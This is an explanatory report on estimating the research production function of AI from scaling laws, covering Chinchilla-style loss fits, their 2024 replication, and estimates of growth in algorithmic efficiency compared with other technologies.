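# Estimating the production function of AI research from scaling laws, and how it compares with other technologies

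## What a research production function is and what scaling laws can add

A research production function relates how fast a technology improves to the effort that goes into improving it. Economists use such functions to work out how much more research a field needs to keep up its pace, and how much faster it would advance on a bigger budget. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes both questions pressing, because its developers are raising their research spending quickly and AI systems have begun to do part of the research. AI developers also have evidence that most fields lack, from controlled experiments on how the quality of a trained model depends on its size, its training data and the computing used to train it. They summarise the results in formulas called scaling laws. Estimating a research production function from scaling laws requires care, because scaling laws describe how to build a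 model with known methods, not how people find better ones.

### Production functions and elasticities

A production function gives the output that a set of inputs yields. Take a workshop whose daily output Q depends on its workers W and its machines M:

Q = W^0.7 × M^0.3

A factory with 100 workers and 100 machines makes 100 units a day. Doubling only the workers raises output to about 162, doubling only the machines raises it to about 123, and doubling both raises it to 200. Economists call this the Cobb–Douglas form, in which each input is raised to a fixed exponent and the results are multiplied.

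The exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed, so one per cent more workers gives this workshop 0.7 per cent more output. On a graph with logarithmic axes, it is the slope of the curve. The Cobb–Douglas form also assumes that enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. With half its machines, the workshop could still make 100 units a day by employing about 135 people. In AI, it is disputed whether computing and researchers can replace each other this smoothly.

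Doubling both inputs doubles the output because the owner could build a second workshop like the first. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) uses this replication argument to show how knowledge differs from other inputs. A second chip factory needs its own machines and staff, but it can use the same chip design. Knowledge therefore enters the formula as a multiplier on everything else, usually written A, and research is the activity that raises A.

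### The law of motion

Research has a production function of its own, with new knowledge as the output. The version that economists now apply to particular technologies comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. With research effort written as R, it reads:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

The left side of the equation is the proportional growth rate of the technology, for example 35 per cent a year. The constant θ only sets the units, and the two exponents are the economically important parameters.

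λ (lambda) describes crowding among researchers at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort gives only 41 per cent more, because teams duplicate each other's work or because the extra recruits are less able. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, call this "stepping on toes". They nevertheless set λ to 1 in their main calculations, partly because they measure effort as spending divided by wages, which already gives less weight to people who earn less. They add that crowding should bite harder when a field tries to double its research within a year than when it grows gradually, a caution that applies to AI more than to corn.

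β (beta) describes what happens as the technology advances. When β is positive, each further doubling of A takes more effort than the one before. Two opposite forces lie behind it. Past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders, but the easiest discoveries also go first, and he compares this to fishing out a pond. He writes the net effect on the absolute flow of new ideas as an exponent φ, and β equals 1 − φ. A positive β is thus compatible with old knowledge being a help. If φ is 0.5, researchers with a larger stock of ideas produce more in absolute terms, though too little more to keep the percentage growth rate up.

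Growth models of the early 1990s in effect set β to zero. They therefore predicted that a constant number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever, and that a larger number would permanently raise the growth rate. Jones proposed his modification because data from industrial economies contradicted that prediction. Bloom and colleagues later found research productivity falling in chips, crops and medicine as well.

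The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, sums up the two exponents. Its meaning follows from the law of motion in two steps. Suppose that A grows at a steady rate g_A while effort grows at a steady rate g_R. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, which requires λ·g_R = β·g_A. Rearranged, this gives

g_A = r · g_R

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and research effort that grows by 10 per cent a year eventually supports growth in A of 12 per cent a year. If effort stays constant instead, the growth rate of A falls by 29 per cent by the time A has doubled, and restoring the old rate takes 1.78 times the effort. If effort never increases, A keeps rising, but as a power of elapsed time (roughly the square, with these values) rather than exponentially.

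As long as both series grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio r, because any pair of λ and β with that ratio fits equally well. When Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and report a β, that β is therefore in effect 1/r.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

Applying the law of motion to AI requires a definition of A, and defining A requires knowing how developers measure a model. A language model is a statistical program that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. Large models have around 100 billion of them, according to Kasy (2026) in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*. Training adjusts the parameters over very many steps to improve the predictions.

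Loss is the standard score. Developers set some text aside before training, then check what probability the trained model gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss, ℓ, is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3, and at one in five the loss would be 1.6. Lower is better, but no model reaches zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. The lowest achievable loss is called the irreducible loss, ℓ₀, and any loss above that is the reducible loss. The test text must be new to the model because a model can fit chance patterns in its training text and then predict new text badly. Kasy uses this problem, called overfitting, to explain why both data and model size matter. More data reduces overfitting, while a larger model picks up patterns that a simpler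 one misses, but the larger model helps only if data is plentiful.

Training compute, T, is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to compute the correction. T is therefore roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. T does not depend on how fast or how cheaply the hardware performs them, a separation that *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) makes explicit.

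### Two layers

The training function turns parameters, data, compute and algorithms into a model of a certain quality. For a fixed set of algorithms, developers usually write it as a scaling law, whose constants they fit to many training runs:

ℓ = ℓ₀ + a/N^α + b/D^δ

This is a production function, although its shape differs from that of the workshop. Because the two terms add, a developer who keeps N fixed cannot bring the loss below ℓ₀ + a/N^α, however much data they collect. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which builds an economic production function on a fitted scaling law, remarks that computer scientists appear to treat the inputs as complements without saying so. If the developer always divides compute optimally between N and D, the loss depends on T alone. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) obtains this shorter form by keeping only the lowest loss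 at each level of compute.

"Algorithms" here means the rest of the recipe: the structure of the network, the training procedure and the choice of data. The research production function describes how people and experiments produce better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress with these two functions and links them through algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Its example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A rose 700-fold, multiplying by about 2.5 each year. Effective compute is A multiplied by T, so a developer can double it by using twice as much compute or a recipe that needs half as much.

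The inputs are human researchers H, the experimental compute X on which they test ideas, and the inference compute K that runs AI systems when those systems do research. Cunningham and colleagues combine the three into a single index of effort, R. They acknowledge that this assumes every kind of input interacts with existing knowledge in the same way. The assumption lets them use the history of human research to calibrate what AI systems might do as researchers.

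Papers in this literature use the same letters for different quantities, sometimes within a single line of argument. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to estimate the law of motion, uses yet another symbol for effort. From here on, this report uses the notation in the left-hand column below.

| Symbol | Quantity | Other usage |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ | Loss | L in Kasy |
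| ℓ₀ | Irreducible loss | E in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* |
| T | Training compute | C in Kasy |
| A | Algorithmic efficiency | A is a fitted coefficient in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* |
| H | Researchers | L in Cunningham and colleagues |
| X | Experimental compute | E in Cunningham and colleagues |
| K | Inference compute used in research | K is physical capital in Jones |
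| R | Research effort | I in Erdil and colleagues, S in Bloom and colleagues |
| β | How fast ideas get harder to find | β is the exponent on data in Kasy |
| δ | Exponent on data in the scaling law | β in Kasy |

### What the experiments reach

For most technologies, economists have two data series, one of results and one of spending. To study chips, Bloom and colleagues compared the steady growth in transistors per chip, about 35 per cent a year, with the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Economists can't tell from those series how dense chips would have become with half the engineers. Often the spending series is missing too. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of light, which has a fine historical record, but gave up because they could not combine the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs into one input. Erdil and colleagues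 add the case of chess programs, where the relevant effort might be that of the few people who work on the best engines or that of everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The two groups grow at very different rates. They report that in many practical cases, no available measure of effort explains the output series significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

AI developers are better placed to estimate the production function for training. Kasy calls the production function of AI "a well-defined object", because every system has an explicit objective and anyone who controls the inputs can measure how performance on it changes. Teams at OpenAI in 2020 and at Google DeepMind in 2022 systematically varied model size and data, and fitted the loss as a function of both. This report tests the claim that these scaling laws measure the training function directly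 and supply a unit of output for the research production function, without measuring that function itself.

Agronomists can also make controlled measurements of how inputs become output, by varying fertiliser plot by plot. A more unusual feature of AI is that researchers can use the curve to convert a new recipe's improvement in loss into a multiple of compute. Suppose that with the established recipe the reducible loss falls as T^(−0.15), which is close to what the exponents of the Google DeepMind study imply, and that a run leaves a reducible loss of 0.50. A new recipe reaches 0.45 with the same compute. The old one would have needed (0.50/0.45)^(1/0.15), or about twice the compute, to reach that loss, so the new recipe has doubled A.

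This conversion matters because loss itself would be a poor measure of A. Erdil and colleagues advise choosing a measure for which exponential growth in effort can eventually produce exponential growth in A. Loss does not allow this because it approaches a floor, whereas the compute needed to reach a given loss can halve repeatedly. A is still inferred, since it depends on the fitted curve and on the performance level at which one compares two recipes, and an error in either directly affects the estimate of r.

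Two papers link scaling laws to research output itself. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes a relation between A and measured performance under which the error rate falls as a power of the compute devoted to improving the technology. The paper justifies this assumption partly by its resemblance to scaling laws, so that resemblance cannot also count as a test of it. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) has stronger evidence. It fits five decades of AI research output with a Cobb–Douglas function in which the elasticity is 0.2 for computing and 0.8 for labour. The 0.2 comes from a separate source of data. With these elasticities, doubling computing alone raises research output by 15 per cent, and doubling the number of people alone raises it by 74 per cent. The paper treats the similarity between 0.2 and the exponents of scaling laws as further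 support, but this support is weak because one exponent concerns the output of a whole field and the other the loss of a single model, and two small numbers can agree by accident. The paper also leaves open how much computing AI research actually used, so the input whose elasticity is in question remains uncertain.

A scaling experiment holds the algorithms fixed and varies the size of the run, so it doesn't measure λ and β, which describe how the algorithms change when research effort changes. To measure those exponents by experiment, a laboratory would have to repeat a year of research from the same starting knowledge, but with half the staff, or with the same staff and a tenth of the experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues regard even the form of the function that combines researchers, AI capabilities and experimental compute as unknown. They ask the companies to publish figures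 on staff and computing budgets, similar to the records that economists who study chips and corn already have.

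## Fitting loss to parameters, data and compute

Developers estimate the training function by training many models, most of them small, and fitting a curve to their losses. The standard example is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which estimated how large a model to train on a given compute budget. Later work corrected its constants but kept its formula.

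### The procedure

To fit the loss, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They trained each size for several different lengths, so that N and D varied independently. In some of these runs, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. A model too small for its budget can't capture enough of the patterns in the text, while one too large is trained on too few tokens. At each budget, the loss therefore falls and then rises as model size increases, and the lowest point marks the best size for that budget.

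The training recipe has to stay the same across the grid, but its settings can take different values in different runs. A setting that suits large models but worsens the results of small ones changes the slope of the fitted curve. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, normally falls during a run. Hoffmann and colleagues matched its decline to the planned length of each run, because a schedule more than 25 per cent too long clearly worsened the result.

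For each run they recorded the final loss. They could use the loss on the training text itself, since no run went through the whole data set and nearly every token was new to the model when it made its prediction. Software then adjusted the five constants in

ℓ = ℓ₀ + a/N^α + b/D^δ

until the predicted losses matched the observed ones as closely as possible. Such a search can settle on a solution that beats only its near neighbours, so they started it from 4,500 combinations of initial values and kept the best result. Above the irreducible loss, a/N^α is the handicap of having only N parameters, and b/D^δ is the cost of stopping after D tokens.

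The last step is to predict runs left out of the fit, preferably larger ones. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The grid implied that a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters would perform better with the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It answered 67.6 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent. This confirmed that a smaller model trained on more tokens would do better, but it hardly tested the fitted constants, since two large runs are too few to determine a curve. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use a stricter design in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fit the curve to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, compare methods on models of 67 to 134 million, and reserve models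 of 268 million for the final test.

### The best split of a compute budget

Suppose a developer can spend T operations, with T ≈ 6ND. (For models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues found this approximation within 10 per cent of a detailed count.) Substituting D = T/(6N) turns the reducible loss into a function of N alone:

a/N^α + b·(6N/T)^δ

A larger model lowers the first term and raises the second. At the best size, a one per cent change in N moves the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, which gives the condition

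α · a/N^α = δ · b/D^δ

Combining this with the budget yields the optimal inputs:

N* = G · (T/6)^(δ/(α+δ))

D* = (1/G) · (T/6)^(α/(α+δ))

where G = (αa/δb)^(1/(α+δ)). The exponents cross over. If the data term shrinks quickly as tokens accumulate (a large δ), more of any extra compute should go into parameters. Putting N* and D* back into the formula shows that both terms then fall at the same rate, so

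ℓ − ℓ₀ ∝ T^(−αδ/(α+δ))

The published constants are ℓ₀ = 1.69, a = 406.4, b = 410.7, α = 0.34 and δ = 0.28. They give an exponent of 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.70, which removes about 30 per cent of what remains. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* uses these diminishing returns to argue that firms will often automate only part of a task because the last gains in accuracy cost too much.

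### The 2024 replication

The appendix of the original study gave reason to doubt the fitted formula. For a model of 67 billion parameters, the formula gave an optimum of 4.1 trillion training tokens, whereas the two methods that located the best runs directly gave 1.5 and 1.7 trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) investigated the discrepancy by refitting the formula to 240 runs. Lacking the original data, it recovered the losses from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart.

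| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀ | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| a | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| b | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| δ | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent on model size, δ/(α+δ) | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |
| Exponent on compute, αδ/(α+δ) | 0.155 | 0.178 |

Two of the constants, ℓ₀ and δ, differ by far more than chance would explain. The new fit also removes the contradiction in the appendix. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, the ratio DeepMind used, while the original constants imply about 70.

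The original confidence interval was also suspiciously narrow, with Hoffmann and colleagues giving the exponent on model size as 0.454 to 0.455. Uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would need about 600,000 runs. One of the original study's lead authors then identified the cause. The team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the software stopped searching too early. It also stopped early each time the team refitted the curve to estimate the uncertainty, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and looked precise. Besiroglu and colleagues had read the losses off a colour scale, which introduces errors, so this explanation also makes their replication more credible.

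The choice of constants also affects estimates of algorithmic efficiency based on the curve. Suppose a new training recipe lowers the loss by 0.01 at Chinchilla's compute. That gain is equivalent to 34 per cent more compute with the original constants and 45 per cent more with the refitted ones. The figure is higher because the estimated reducible loss is smaller with the refitted constants, so the same 0.01 is a larger share of it.

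### A separate elasticity for each input

A series of spending and results would not be enough to estimate α and δ separately. If developers always split compute optimally, N and D rise together, and only the combined exponent on compute can be estimated. Economists face the same problem when they try to separate λ from β during steady growth. The grid avoids this problem by including runs that nobody would choose for a finished product, such as a large model trained on little text.

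With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157, of which 0.081 comes from its limited size and 0.075 from its limited data. Adding either one per cent more parameters or one per cent more tokens would lower the reducible loss by about 0.18 per cent, as the condition for an optimum requires. For Gopher, the figures are 0.10 per cent for parameters and 0.26 per cent for tokens. The elasticities therefore depend on the current numbers of parameters and tokens, unlike those of a Cobb–Douglas function, which are constant.

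The curve also shows how much extra data a smaller model needs to reach the same loss. A model half the size of Chinchilla needs 2.6 times the tokens and 30 per cent more training compute. A model a quarter of the size needs 21 times the tokens and five times the compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of data is enough to match Chinchilla's loss. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. When the two exponents are equal, σ is 1/(1+α), or about 0.74 here, against 1 for Cobb–Douglas. Parameters and data are therefore complements, though some substitution is possible. This σ applies to the inputs of a training run, not to researchers and experimental compute.

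Developers now use this trade-off. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a smaller model trained for much longer takes less compute to run. In the example above, using 30 per cent more training compute produces a model that needs about half as much compute to process each token. Models trained this way do not have the loss-minimising ratio of tokens to parameters, so analysts need to know N and D separately to predict their loss.

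### Running short of data

Because the terms add, a fixed stock of text limits what compute can achieve. The refitted constants show how quickly the limit begins to matter for a developer who starts from Chinchilla:

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss removed if tokens and parameters both grow | Reducible loss removed if tokens stay at 1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 34% | 29% |
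| 100 times | 56% | 42% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 47% |

At first the shortage has little effect, but the values in the right-hand column can never exceed 52 per cent. That column assumes that the model learns nothing from repeated text. The middle column would apply if repeated text were as good as new text, so the true values should lie between the two columns unless repetition harms the model.

In an earlier OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters for 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes over a data set of 23 billion. They saw no overfitting except possibly in the largest models. When they deliberately restricted the data and trained until the loss on unseen text stopped improving, doubling the data set lowered the total loss by about 6 per cent, so repeating text did not fully replace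 new text. They estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. These results concern small models and one collection of web pages, and they do not show how much a second or tenth pass helps at present scales.

Kasy, who treats scaling laws as the production function of AI, regards data as the most fundamental constraint because the supply of human text is finite. Other fields run out of data sooner. In his view, reliable prediction from the human genome may need data from more people than are alive, and forecasters of the American economy have only one recovery from the 2008 crisis to learn from. He also concludes from the scaling curves that a company could not dominate AI through clever algorithms alone, but the curves cannot support this because every run behind them uses the same algorithms.

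### Why the two major studies disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows as T^0.73 and the best number of tokens as T^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following them would make the model about 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times the data, while one following Hoffmann and colleagues would raise both about threefold. Several companies followed the earlier advice and trained very large models on around 300 billion tokens each, so correcting it improved algorithmic efficiency.

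Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained why their result differed from the older one. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this with over 900 runs, reproducing the older result on two data sets and then changing the set-up step by step.

| Set-up | Exponent on model size |
|---|---|
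| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84–0.86 |
| Counting the compute of the final layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and other optimiser settings tuned to model size, without decay | 0.50–0.52 |

The series starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw fit gave 0.88, which they then adjusted to 0.73 to account for batch size, the amount of text per training step.

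Leaving out the final layer, which converts the model's internal numbers into token probabilities, understates compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models in the experiment and about 90 per cent for the smallest. Warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.6 billion tokens in the older set-up, longer than the entire optimal run of some small models. Both errors distort the results most for small models, which steepens the fitted line. Learning-rate decay, the suspected cause, turned out to matter little.

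Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers and make up much of a small model. Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla formula to exclude these parameters too and, over the range of model sizes in the Kaplan study, obtained an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also explain why the Kaplan study found that loss falls only as T^(−0.057). Its curve has no ℓ₀ term, so it describes the total loss, most of which no amount of compute can remove. Its exponent must therefore be smaller than the exponent for the reducible loss.

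The two explanations give different weight to how parameters are counted, which accounts for most of the gap in Pearce and Song but less than half of the change in the table above. Under both, the error arose at small scale, and parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

By 2026 that dispute was history. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues arguably the most popular, and list several papers from 2025 and 2026 that extend it to

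ℓ = ℓ₀ + (a/N^α + b/D^δ)^γ

The additional exponent γ lets a shortage of one input change the value of the other. When γ equals 1, the formula reduces to the original.

### How far the exponents carry over

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on two other datasets and found an exponent on model size of 0.50 for C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 for GitHub code. Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which fewer tokens per parameter were optimal when the data was better. The split between parameters and data looks fairly stable, with some dependence on data quality.

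However, the stability of the split is weak evidence about the exponent on compute, because the split depends only on the ratio of α to δ. Parameters and data should grow equally whether α and δ are both 0.2 or both 0.5, but the reducible loss falls as T^(−0.10) in the first case and as T^(−0.25) in the second. Many studies could therefore agree on equal growth and still disagree widely about how much a tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss. Only the exponent on compute matters for converting better recipes into multiples of compute.

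Within the standard transformer, architecture has a fairly small effect on loss. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth 40-fold at a fixed number of parameters, and the loss changed by only a few per cent. Other designs need another variable. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Hoffmann and colleagues cite evidence that additional experts help less as the model grows. The constants ℓ₀, a and b do not carry over between studies that tokenize text differently, because the loss is an average per token.

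### Judging a published fit

A formula's errors on larger, held-out runs are more informative than how closely it matches the runs used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) compares the standard formula with one that couples N and D. On one data set, the formulas explain 99.5 and 99.8 per cent of the variation in loss. However, the standard formula has three times the error when predicting models larger than those in the fit. The coupled formula's advantage nearly disappears on the runs furthest from the fit, so the distance of the test runs also matters.

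A single fitted curve is safe to use only close to the data, so a forecast further out needs a range that covers all the curves that fit about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of runs and searched for curves that matched the data at least as well as the one the usual software returned. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed for a given loss differed between the curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of this spread comes from imperfect searches, which better software can fix. But in an artificial example, two curves whose fitting errors were within one per cent of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

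The small models need careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 random hyperparameter settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. They also found that six ways of counting parameters made little difference to how well the law described the loss. This is consistent with Pearce and Song, who were concerned with the best split of compute between parameters and data. Exponents from different studies still may not be comparable if the studies counted parameters differently.

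It also matters whether the curve includes an irreducible loss, ℓ₀, and over what range of compute it holds. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, fit a power law without ℓ₀ between 10^18 and 10^20 operations, and note that the result depends on that range. Such a curve can predict loss well within the range, but far beyond it the predicted loss would approach zero.

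Finally, papers should report fitted constants to enough digits and publish the data used to fit them. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that rounding δ from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the original study inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. They found the unrounded value only in comments in that study's source file. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many leave out details needed to reproduce their results. It offers a checklist for reporting these details, but warns that no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

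## Measuring algorithmic progress as compute saved

Comparing how much compute recipes from different years need for the same result shows how algorithmic efficiency, A, has changed over time. This history is the output series in the law of motion. Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the most direct method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They re-implemented models that came after the 2012 image classifier AlexNet and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's performance. By 2019 the compute required had fallen 44-fold, so A had doubled about every 16 months, or grown 1.7-fold a year.

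Doing the same for language models would mean retraining a decade's worth of them at several sizes. Most researchers instead use developers' published results. These come from models that vary widely in size and age, so researchers need a single formula that accounts for both.

### Adding the year to the scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, built such a formula by letting each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass. Let t be the number of years since some reference date. A model with N parameters then performs like a model from the reference date with N·e^(nt) parameters, and its D training tokens are worth D·e^(mt) tokens. The scaling law becomes

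ℓ = ℓ₀ + a/(N·e^(nt))^α + b/(D·e^(mt))^δ

The new constants n and m are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Comparing models of different sizes from the same year gives an estimate of α, and comparing models of the same size from different years gives an estimate of the product αn. Dividing this product by α gives n, and the same steps applied to the data term give m.

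Since T is about 6ND, multiplying the effective parameters by the effective tokens gives an effective compute of e^((n+m)t) × T. Algorithmic efficiency is therefore A = e^((n+m)t), and it doubles every ln 2/(n+m) years. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every three years and data efficiency doubled every year, A would double every nine months.

The formula assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on a model's scale, so three years of better algorithms make each parameter more useful by the same factor in a small model as in a large one. Most of the dispute about these estimates concerns this assumption.

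### A residual, as in economics

Economists measure productivity growth in much the same way. Suppose the output of the workshop described earlier, W^0.7 × M^0.3, grows by 5 per cent in a year when the owner adds 2 per cent more workers and 4 per cent more machines. The extra inputs account for 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6 percentage points of the growth. The remaining 2.4 points are the Solow residual, named after the economist Robert Solow, which economists attribute to better methods. Cunningham and colleagues point out that A is the same kind of quantity, the improvement in AI that growth in training compute does not account for.

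Because A is calculated as a residual, it absorbs every error in the rest of the calculation. For example, if the reducible loss of the best models falls by 30 per cent in a year while their training compute quadruples, the estimated growth in A depends on the scaling exponent. With the exponent of 0.155 implied by the original Chinchilla constants, the fall in loss is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, so A must have grown 2.5-fold. With the refitted exponent of 0.178, it is equivalent to only a 7.4-fold increase, so A grew 1.9-fold. The residual also includes the effects of anything the formula leaves out, such as better training text or a way of running the test that gives better scores.

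Ho and colleagues used the form of the Chinchilla law but estimated its exponents and the yearly trends together from historical models, rather than taking the exponents from controlled experiments.

### The estimate for language models

The sample began with over 400 models that developers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. About 231 had a known date, parameter count, number of training tokens and loss. They spanned 2012 to 2023 and eight orders of magnitude of training compute. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper, so that papers reporting many similar models would not dominate.

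Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). A therefore grew 2.7-fold a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold), a figure later papers usually round to three. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar midpoint, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Versions that let the scaling exponents change over time predicted the left-out models almost as well as the preferred one, so the historical data give little evidence on whether algorithmic progress depends on scale.

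The trend, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain in A. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Measured in doublings, somewhat under two thirds of the growth in effective compute came from training compute. A separate calculation averages each factor's contribution to the fall in loss over every order in which the factors could be added. It attributes 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to scale and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms.

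Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving. Ho and colleagues say that their data contain no gain even half that size, and they decline to conclude that current methods would let a tiny model match a huge one. They also warn that better algorithms and larger runs arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. In a note on selection bias, Whitfill (2025) examines a related problem, the correlation between a model's compute and its measured efficiency. According to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, correcting for this correlation may reduce the estimated gain by about a factor of ten. Over nine years, that reduction would lower the growth rate only from about 3.0-fold to 2.4-fold a year.

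### Later estimates

Ho and colleagues studied pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model through post-training, for instance by training it on worked examples or rewarding correct answers, and they find better ways to use it. Two of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect cover this whole process. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that A grows 3.5-fold a year, and Anson Ho (2026) estimates in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* that it grows tenfold.

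*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaced loss with an index that combines scores from many tests. This work, mostly by the research institute Epoch AI, underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its growth rates for A are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites it for a doubling time for A of roughly 4.5 months, or about sixfold growth a year.

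| Source | What becomes cheaper | Growth in A per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet at classifying images, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Reaching a given loss in pre-training with little compute, 2012–2023 | About 1.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | Reaching a given loss in pre-training with the compute of leading models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
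| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Reaching a given loss in pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | The whole development process | 3.5-fold |
| Chan and colleagues, from Epoch's index | Reaching a given score on the index | About 6-fold |
| Anson Ho (2026) | The whole development process | 10-fold |

After five years, growth of 2.1-fold a year multiplies A by about 40, and tenfold annual growth multiplies it by 100,000. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and Berg (2025), who found that the move to reasoning models, which generate long chains of working before they answer, was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Pre-training loss does not reflect this gain, and the gain requires more compute each time someone uses the model. The higher estimates also rest on weaker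 data. Any error in T carries over directly to the residual, and Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of training compute for models released since 2024 are uncertain.

Compute saved also misses some improvements. A faster way of running the same arithmetic can cut the time and energy of a training run, but it doesn't show up in A because the number of operations stays the same. Changes that mainly make large runs less likely to fail don't show up in A either.

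### Rebuilding the gains by experiment

If A rose 22,000-fold, researchers should be able to find the inventions responsible. Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time and measure how much worse the model performs. They replaced single components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older versions and recorded how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

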